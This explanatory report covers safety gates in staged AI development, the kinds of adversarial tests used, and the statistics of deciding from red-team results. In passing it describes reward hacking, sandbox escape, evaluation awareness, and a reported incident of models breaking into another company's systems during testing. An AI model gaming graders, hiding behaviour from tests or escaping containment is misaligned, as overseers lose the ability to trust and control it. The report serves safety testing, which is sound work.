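# Safety gates in staged AI development: using adversarial test results to decide whether to proceed

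## What a development stage, a safety gate and an adversarial test are

A safety gate is a point in an AI model's development where the developer reviews evidence about the model, most of it from tests, and may continue only if that evidence meets stated conditions. Many of the tests are adversarial, meaning that people or other AI models deliberately try to make the model misbehave, to defeat its protections or to break the isolation around it. Development runs through stages, and each new stage changes who can use the model and what it can affect. The best-known gate comes before public release, but there can be others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes a safety review before each move to a new stage.

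This report covers general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Training adjusts the weights until the network they define produces useful text, computer code or actions.

### One model in five stages

Developers divide AI development into stages in different ways, and the stages overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists six, from data collection to monitoring after release. A hypothetical model, Larch, can illustrate what changes at the stages that matter most for safety gates.

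In the first stage, pre-training, Larch's developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and images, using tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no tools and does not carry out tasks. A few dozen engineers have access to it. The model cannot reach anything outside the computers that store it, so the main worry is theft. A spy who copies the weights gets the model without the protections the developer planned to add later.

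In reinforcement learning (RL), Larch attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned higher scores. If the tasks are repairs to faulty software, Larch needs a command line and the ability to run code. No customers and almost no employees have access to the model yet, but thousands of copies are already taking actions. The developer runs them in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with few privileges. A copy may tamper with the grader instead of repairing the software, which researchers call reward hacking, or it may find a gap in the sandbox and reach real systems outside. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular moments, and testers can examine them while the run continues.

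The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use only within the organisation that built it. Two thousand employees now use Larch for practical work. It can read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. Some staff use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals hinder research. An employee could misuse such a system, and the system could leak secrets or damage the research it is helping with, including work on its own successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will all pass through this stage before anyone outside the company sees them.

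A limited release then gives Larch to a hundred outside firms under contract. They use it through an interface that logs their requests, with refusals and filters switched on. Larch can act on whatever systems those firms connect to it. Outsiders can now misuse it, but only on a small scale, and the developer can cut off access within minutes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of gradual start for AI agents, after a "shadow mode" in which the agent can read live data but change nothing.

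After general release, anyone with an account can use Larch, and millions of strangers can look for ways around its safeguards at once. The developer can still withdraw the model if it stays on the developer's servers, but not after publishing the weights.

The number of users grows at every stage, but the danger doesn't necessarily grow with it. Larch arguably has the most reach during internal deployment, when its safeguards are also weakest. A scheme that saves its most careful testing for the end would therefore test Larch less carefully at what may be its most dangerous stage.

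### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers give it as much help as possible. Testers might give Larch forty hacking exercises, good tools, plenty of computing time and several attempts at each exercise. Drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. It matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A model that refuses to hack also hasn't shown whether it could, so testers prefer a version without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a developer may train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, in which case no such version exists and somebody has to build one for the test.

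Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want testers to estimate the upper bound of a model's ability, using at least as much effort as a real attacker would. That is the right aim, but Bowen and colleagues observe that nobody can be sure of having elicited everything a model can do, so in practice a capability score is closer to a lower bound.

In adversarial testing of safeguards, a red team, a group whose job is to attack, tries to get past protections that are already in place. Its members reword forbidden requests, split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or, where the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, train it to stop refusing. Developers also use "red teaming" in a wider sense. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both discovering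 new risks and stress-testing existing protections. These two aims require different versions of the model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that an early version without safeguards can reveal risks from new abilities but cannot reveal gaps in safeguards it does not yet have.

Alignment testing measures what the model tends to do when nobody is attacking it or asking for anything improper. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alignment as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Testers might give Larch a tedious chore, leave an unauthorised shortcut in plain view, and count how often it takes the shortcut. A model may be able to do something harmful but never do it. It may also behave better because it recognises the test, a problem known as evaluation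 awareness. Short tests also give little evidence of how a model behaves over many hours, and more realistic tests help with this. After incidents during internal use of a model for long-running tasks, OpenAI built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed.

Containment testing checks whether the sandboxes, network barriers and access rights around a model can hold it. OpenAI has teams of its own strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be out of reach. The best attacker is often a checkpoint from the same training run that must be contained, and such a test could itself go wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL training therefore require a safety analysis before these exercises, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

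### The usual order, and when it has to change

Most published company frameworks follow the same sequence, which Bengio and colleagues summarise as a capability evaluation before safeguards are added, then an analysis of the remaining risk once they are in place, often with red-team results as evidence. For Larch, the hacking exercises might show that the model could guide an amateur through a break-in. The developer would then add a classifier that blocks such requests, check the identity of some customers and tighten the protection of the weights. A red team would attack the model and its safeguards, and reviewers would judge the two together.

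This order makes sense because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so the developer first wants to know which ones the model needs. Attacking safeguards is also uninformative until they are close to their final form.

Neither the capability evaluation nor the red-team result is enough alone, because the same red-team result can support opposite decisions depending on the model's capabilities. Bowen and colleagues considered four combinations. A model with no dangerous ability and reliable refusals is probably safe to release, even as published weights. If the ability is absent but the refusals are weak, release may still be acceptable, though the weak refusals are a warning about the next, stronger model. A model with a dangerous ability and strong refusals may be tolerable on the developer's own servers, with restrictions, but its weights must stay secret. If a model has a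 dangerous ability and complies with dangerous requests, no form of release is acceptable until the safeguards improve.

The sequence assumes that a developer can train a model first and evaluate it afterwards. That fails when training is itself dangerous. A developer needs a trained model to run a capability evaluation, but during the RL run that produces it, the model may become a skilled hacker of unknown strength while it has command-line access inside a sandbox. The developer must then test containment and gather some evidence of alignment before the run, using other models.

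OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations about its models' behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Campos and colleagues would move much of the work even earlier. The developer would model the risks, set the thresholds and prepare the safeguards while planning the run, using scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to the resulting performance. The drawback is that the evidence then comes from a smaller model or a forecast. Someone has to argue that it also applies to the larger model, and that argument is weakest for abilities that appear unexpectedly. Campos and colleagues accept this, and still ask for repeated measurement during training.

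A test can also cause harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites this as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before release. Tests of hacking ability need sound containment as much as training runs do.

### What can happen at a gate

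The gating criterion is the condition that test results must satisfy. A developer may set it in advance or leave it to judgement at the time. Either way, the decision has four possible outcomes.

A go lets the work proceed as planned. A conditional go lets it proceed with limits. For example, employees may use Larch, but only in two departments and without internet access. A hold pauses the work until there is more evidence or repairs are made. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for government regulation, lists more tests, more safeguards and further training on different data as things a regulator could demand at a release gate when the tests fall short. A no-go stops the work. Although a hold that never ends is a no-go in practice, the distinction is useful because the developer can state what would end a hold.

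A gate decision can wrongly let an unsafe model through (a false go) or delay a safe one (a false hold). How often a test leads to each mistake depends on error rates and sample sizes. A stricter criterion generally means fewer false goes but more false holds.

### Three forms of criterion

The simplest criterion is a numerical score. For example, Larch may go to general release if red-team attacks succeed in fewer than 1 in 200 attempts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* sets release gates this way, with maximums for scores that should be low and minimums for scores that should be high. Campos and colleagues link two numbers, one for risk and one for control. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control,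 it pauses development.

A numerical threshold is hard to argue with on the day of the decision, when a release date is near and many people want to proceed, but it measures only a proxy for what matters. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed basing common capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But the company's chief scientist conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

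A described capability threshold is a written statement of a dangerous ability. For Larch, it could be "The model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended company network without expert help." Crossing the threshold triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The description stays close to the harm that people fear and remains useful when a particular test becomes outdated. But no exercise reproduces it exactly, so somebody must decide whether, for instance, success in 9 out of 40 exercises amounts to the ability described, and two honest reviewers could disagree.

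The remaining form is a reviewed argument. Larch's developer might write that staff can safely use the model for coding because it has no route to the internet, monitors catch most unauthorised actions, and the rest would do little damage before someone noticed. The developer attaches evidence for each claim, and reviewers outside the project look for flaws. A fully developed argument of this kind is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives much the same definition. Unlike a single score, an argument can combine all four kinds of test. Its quality depends on the reviewers, who need the authority to reject it.

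Developers can combine these forms. They may use a described threshold to decide when extra safeguards are needed, a score as evidence that the model is near that threshold, and a reviewed argument to decide whether the safeguards are enough.

### Gates on training and gates on release

A release gate controls who may use a finished model, while a training gate controls whether a training run may start or continue past a certain checkpoint. Some rules include both kinds of gate. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the lower of two danger levels, and during development as well for models that reach the higher one.

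Many early AI safety policies concentrated on the release gate. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains why this seemed natural by comparing it with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. The main risk from those products falls on the buyer and begins with the sale, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even before it is sold. Suppose Larch is tested thoroughly in the week before its release. Those tests would come too late to prevent a thief from copying the weights in the second month, an employee from misusing the model in the fifth, or a copy of Larch from sabotaging an experiment in between.

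A developer can take a model off the market or stop its own staff from using it, but METR notes that stopping a training run does not remove the risk that someone steals the weights that already exist. At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants better forecasting before training, stronger security for the weights and monitoring of internal use. It considers tests before release probably necessary but not sufficient.

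Earlier gates are harder to operate because there is less evidence to go on, a hold leaves expensive chips idle, and the system being tested keeps changing. A public model is released in versions, and each release is a natural point for a decision. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system can change continuously, through further fine-tuning and new connections to other systems, without any such point. An approval given in March may therefore not cover the system as it exists in June.

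## What one round of testing can show

Suppose the developer freezes one version of Larch, so that the model tested is the one customers will get. A red team sends it 300 harmful requests, and a grader marks each answer as a refusal or a failure. The developer has set a pass mark, the most failures Larch can have and still be released.

We assume for now that every request has the same chance of producing a failure and that no result influences another. Adversarial tests rarely meet these assumptions, but the simple case shows how much testing a gate needs even under favourable conditions.

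### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose the developer considers a model that fails once in 100 harmful requests too dangerous to release, and one that fails once in 1,000 acceptable. In a test of 300 trials, a dangerous model may pass by chance (a false go), or an acceptable one may fail the test by chance (a false hold). The binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of failures in 300 independent trials, and therefore the probability of each mistake.

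| Failures allowed in 300 trials | False go, if Larch fails 1 in 100 | False hold, if Larch fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 42% | 0.4% |

Allowing one failure instead of none nearly eliminates false holds, but the dangerous model then passes four times as often. With 300 trials, no pass mark makes both errors small. With 1,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, the chance of a false go is 3% and the chance of a false hold is 0.4%.

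The 5% in the first row is the chance that a dangerous model passes, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous can be much higher. If 90 of every 100 candidate models were dangerous, four or five of them would pass, along with about seven of the ten acceptable ones, so more than a third of the models that passed would be dangerous.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a developer needs from two judgements: how much worse it is to proceed with a dangerous model than to hold back an acceptable one, and how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. If wrongly proceeding is 100 times worse, the developer should proceed only when the odds against danger are at least 100 to 1. If the odds were even before the test, a clean result must be at least 100 times more likely from an acceptable model than from a dangerous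 one. Kaur assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one, so the developer needs 915 clean trials if "dangerous" means one failure in 100 trials, and 92,097 if it means one in 10,000.

Nobody can measure how the harm of passing an unsafe model compares with the harm of stopping a safe one, and the prior odds that a new kind of model is unsafe are largely guesswork. The calculation doesn't settle where the pass mark should be, but it requires the developer to write down both estimates, which a reviewer can then dispute.

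### What a clean result rules out

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, warns that a trial with no observed adverse events does not show that the treatment is harmless. Reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

There is a simple formula for the "how many" part. If the failure rate is p, one trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

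(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for small patient trials. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that did not appear in trials.

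After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. If Larch later receives a million harmful requests, that result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 9,900. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or 4,603 for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,740 trials for 95% confidence, by the same binomial calculation. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because extending a test after a bad result gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass.

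Verifying a safeguard takes far more tests when its true failure rate is just below the allowed limit. *How many to sample?*, a set of guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, calculates the sample needed when the true rate is 1%. Bringing the expected 95% upper limit down to 1.1% takes 29,799 observations, and bringing it down to 1.05% takes 113,244.

Public test sets are much smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520, so a clean run gives an upper limit of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would produce a clean run on AdvBench 59% of the time.

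### Where adversarial tests break the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use, but a red team picks attacks it expects to work. Four successes in 300 attacks therefore do not mean that 1.3% of future requests will succeed. That figure is probably too high for ordinary users, who aren't attacking, and may be too low for criminals with more patience than the testers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in automated red teaming. These methods favour prompts that cause severe failures, so they find more such failures, but their results no longer show how probable those failures are.

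Attackers also adapt. An expert may try a hundred wordings, each based on the result of the last. Kaur counts this as one trial, because a second independent trial would need a different person starting again without shared notes. Counting the hundred wordings separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. After release, thousands of people can copy a working attack once somebody publishes it, so there may be no failures for months and then many at once.

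Even a fixed list of prompts contains less information than its length suggests, because the prompts are often variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation of results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. A clean result then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always weakens a clean result.

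Failures are hard to count because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for one small model, testing each prompt once gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts. Testing once misses more when a single harmful answer counts as a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 plainly harmful requests without any special attack. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

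A red-team success rate therefore means little without the number of tries behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that compared one attack method, with 392 tries per request, against another with a single final try. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with 98% probability. They also show how an imperfect grader distorts the result. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is

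(share of real failures that the grader catches) × α + (share of safe answers that it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

When a model's true failure rate is near zero, most of the failures a grader reports are false flags. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would report about three failures in 300 trials of a perfect model. If the gate allows no failures, it would wrongly hold that model back 95% of the time. A grader that misses failures makes a model look safer than it is. If it catches only 80% of failures, 2,995 clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

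Finally, deployment differs from the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But without an argument connecting the test to deployment, a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on failures with another. For example, OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the failures in the incidents with its long-running model, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

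### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Importance sampling can estimate how often rare failures occur without millions of tests. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each answer by the ratio between its probability under the original model and its probability under the version that produced it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. However, harmless rewording of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the risk of another.

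*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling across many versions of school mathematics problems, concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause errors. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. A test too small to detect that difference would have given them all the same clean result.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test requests to forecast the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. For each test request, they measure p, the probability of a harmful output, even if the model nearly always refuses. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to make the forecast for the larger set. In experiments on dangerous chemicals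 and biological substances, they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That is impressive for a sample one hundredth the size, but the method assumes that deployment requests resemble test requests and that attackers don't adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that rare inputs can cause such errors. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A better forecasting formula can't help when common prompts carry little information about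 the rare kind.

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by approaching the rare event in steps. For example, they might find the worst tenth of responses, generate more prompts like those that caused them, and then take the worst tenth of the new responses. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of severe behaviour, but the behaviour was excessively long or repetitive output. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as frequencies in deployment.

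In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the forecast failure rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by about a factor of ten, and that the method can't detect failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This is probably the best evidence a release gate can get about common misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who will change their approach in response to the new model, because the conversations were all with an older one.

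### What a red team can report instead of a failure rate

A red team can report how much effort a successful attack took. Suppose ten expert teams each spend 40 hours attacking Larch, without sharing notes, and none succeeds. Treating each team as one trial gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the chance that another team of similar skill would succeed in 40 hours. Although the teams spent 400 hours in total, this limit doesn't apply to a single team that spends 400 hours. If two teams instead succeed, after 7 and 31 hours, the report should also list the eight that gave up at 40, because an average of the two successful times would make the attack look easier than it was.

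Automated testing has a similar measure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a calibrated lower bound on how many responses a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears.

Reviewers also need to know which methods, languages and tools the teams tried and which they left out. Finding no failures with English text prompts gives little reason for confidence in a model that also accepts images and lets customers fine-tune it.

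The results can also be used to estimate the chance that the next successful attack will use a new method. If the teams record 60 successful attacks on an early version of Larch, and 12 of them use a method that appears only once in the record, the Good–Turing estimate, a classical statistical estimate, puts that chance at 12/60, or 20%. Fixing the known methods would then leave many others unfixed. The estimate assumes that future attackers resemble the testers, and a falling rate of discoveries may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas. Bringing in a new team is a useful way to check whether they have.

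### Showing that an ability is present or absent

Capability evaluations often test whether a model can do something at all, rather than how often it fails, so one success can be enough. If Larch breaks into a realistic test network once, and the testers confirm that the break-in was real and that nobody had leaked the answer, Larch has the ability. It may still not succeed reliably, which matters if the threshold requires a certain success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise accept red teaming as an "existence proof" even when its numbers can't be used for comparisons.

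A single failure can be evidence in a model's favor when the question is how often it fails. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times on 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%.

A model's failure to demonstrate an ability is harder to interpret than a success. If Larch solves none of 40 hacking exercises, the upper limit on its success rate is about 7%, but only for similar exercises with the same tools, prompts and time. Running 4,000 more would lower that limit but wouldn't show what Larch could do with better software or a month of specialised training. Jones and colleagues point out that even an optimised search can miss a behaviour by targeting the wrong kind of attack or by getting stuck.

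Testers can measure how well their search works by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the ability they are looking for. Kaur gives an invented example in which a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results, if dangerous models fail once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones half as often. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model, which is weak evidence. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Even a good detection rate may not carry over to a new model, particularly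 one that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Safety margins and their cost

No test shows the full extent of an ability, so a developer can set the score that triggers action below the dangerous level. The gap between the two is a safety margin.

Suppose experts judge that Larch would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of one type of hacking exercise with the best possible elicitation. The developer tests it on 40 exercises and believes that skilled attackers could get a success rate ten percentage points higher than its own testers can. Because of chance, a model that solves 14 of the 40, or 35%, could have a true success rate of up to about 49%. Adding the ten points for better elicitation gives 59%, just under the dangerous level, so the developer sets the trigger at 15 solved exercises. During a training run, the trigger would have to be lower to allow for what the model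 may learn before the next test.

Holding whenever a model solves more than 14 of 40 exercises also produces more false holds. A model with a true solve rate of 40%, which skilled attackers would raise to 50%, is below the dangerous level, but it would still exceed 14 about two times in three. The developer would then pay for idle chips, or for safeguards that legitimate users don't need.

More testing reduces the chance of holding back an acceptable model. With 400 independent exercises, the allowance for chance shrinks from 14 points to about 4, so the trigger can rise to 45%, and the same acceptable model exceeds it only about 2% of the time. But more exercises can't show whether the ten points allowed for elicitation are enough. If attackers can add 30 points, Larch could pass the larger test and still be dangerous. The developer can reduce that part of the margin only by improving its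 own elicitation, for example by giving testers better tools and time to fine-tune the model. When a score falls between the trigger and the dangerous level, improving elicitation during the hold is often more useful than repeating the same test.

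## Deciding on partial results across several gates

Larch goes through several gates before release, and the results at each one arrive piece by piece. Extra tests make a false go less likely if Larch has to pass all of them, but more likely if a single pass is enough, because a dangerous model could pass one by chance.

### Several gates in a row

Suppose there are three gates, one during training, one before internal deployment and one before release, and each catches 70% of dangerous models. If the gates' mistakes are independent, a dangerous model that passes one gate is no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the next. In that case, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of dangerous models pass all three.

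In practice the gates' mistakes are probably not independent. Some models may recognise tests and behave well in all of them, or the developer may use the same AI grader, with the same weakness, at every gate. If 20% of dangerous models pass all three gates because of a shared weakness, and each gate catches 70% of the rest, the share that gets through is 20% + 80% × 2.7%, or about 22%. A fourth gate of the same kind would only lower it to 20.6%. A fourth gate that catches just 40% of dangerous models, but catches the same share of those the other gates always miss, would lower it to 13%.

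Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how strongly the errors of real gates coincide. But gates can still be chosen using their advice that a less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

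A developer can't tell from each gate's catch rate how much the gates' errors overlap. Three gates that each catch 70% of all dangerous models could together miss as few as none or as many as 30%. To find out, the developer would have to run the same set of deliberately dangerous models through all three gates and count how many pass every one. Also, if Larch learns to hack only after the first gate, only two gates can catch it, and even if their errors are independent, 9% of such models get through.

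Extra gates also stop more safe models. If each of the three gates wrongly stops 5% of safe models, and these errors are independent, 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³) are delayed at least once. A developer who finds this too many delays might let a model proceed if it passes any two of the three gates. That would cut false holds to 0.7%, but it would raise the share of dangerous models getting through from 2.7% to 21.6%, about as large an increase as the shared blind spot causes. Making each gate more accurate is a better way to reduce the delays.

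### Looking before the testing is finished

At a single gate, the developer may want to look at the results before all the tests are finished. Suppose testing one frozen version of Larch takes five weeks, and managers review the results every Friday and will release the model as soon as the results look good enough.

Statisticians test a claim by assuming its opposite, the null hypothesis, and calculating a p-value, which is the probability of results at least this favourable to the claim if the null hypothesis were true. A 5% test accepts the claim when the p-value is below 0.05, so it accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time if the results are examined only once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that the false-positive rate rises to 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and that somebody who never stops looking is certain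 to get a false positive eventually. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% for five entirely separate tests because successive looks share most of their data.

These percentages and the boundaries below limit false gos only when the developer tests the claim that Larch is safe enough. The null hypothesis is then that Larch is dangerous, so a false positive is a false go. If the developer instead tests the claim that Larch is dangerous, a false positive is a false hold, and the 5% does not limit false gos. A developer who reports "no significant evidence of danger" has therefore controlled only false holds, the less important error.

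Pocock's correction fixes the number of looks in advance and requires a stricter p-value at each look, 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten. In a lymphoma trial he used as an illustration, the p-value at the fifth look was between 0.0158 and 0.05, and he judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare this boundary with two others. Peto's demands very strong evidence at every early look and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts even stricter and relaxes gradually. For five evenly spaced looks, the p-value has to be below these levels:

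| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Suppose the developer plans 1,500 trials in batches of 300, and "dangerous" means one failure in 100 trials. If the first batch has no failures, the p-value is 0.049, and an uncorrected test would pass Larch in the first week. Under Pocock's boundary, a clean run passes at the second look. Under O'Brien–Fleming it passes at the third, which also tolerates up to two failures in the 900 trials so far. At the last look, O'Brien–Fleming permits eight failures in 1,500, as many as a single uncorrected test would, while Pocock permits six. (These levels come from two-sided medical tests, so they are approximate here.)

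The O'Brien–Fleming boundary seems the better choice for a safety gate. Red teams are still learning how a model behaves in the first week, so an early clean result deserves the least trust. The boundary also sacrifices very little statistical power if testing runs to the end.

Both boundaries assume a fixed timetable, and real testing rarely keeps to one. Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the permitted false-positive rate, written α, as a budget to spend. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their formulas for the share of the budget spent by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in:

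Pocock-like: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming-like: 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that makes the total equal α when t = 1, which is 1.96 for a 5% budget. Halfway through testing, the first formula has used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.6. The developer can then move a review forward or add one, and calculate the new boundary from the remaining budget. But the review dates must not depend on the results. If the product team calls an extra review because this week's numbers look good, the guarantee no longer holds.

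Ciolino and colleagues explain that a "futility" look, which can end a trial early if it is unlikely to succeed, doesn't raise the false-positive rate but does raise the chance of rejecting an effective treatment. At a gate, the only errors that stopping early for bad results can add are false holds. Developers can therefore require less evidence to stop than to pass. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, did this at its first look, requiring a difference of 2.37 standard errors to signal harm but 4.33 to show benefit. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* describes a second budget, β, for the errors that early stopping adds, which lets a developer limit false holds as well.

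All this assumes that the model under test stays the same. A model changes during an RL run, so a clean result from Monday's checkpoint can't simply be added to Friday's. Each checkpoint needs its own test, and the run continues only while every checkpoint passes, as with gates in a row. Repeated checks give developers many chances to detect a persistent danger, but they also interrupt safe runs. With 20 checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of safe runs would stop at least once.

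### Methods that allow a look at any time

Newer methods use e-values in place of p-values, which lets testers check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. A bettor is unlikely to win a lot in a fair game, so large winnings are evidence against the null hypothesis.

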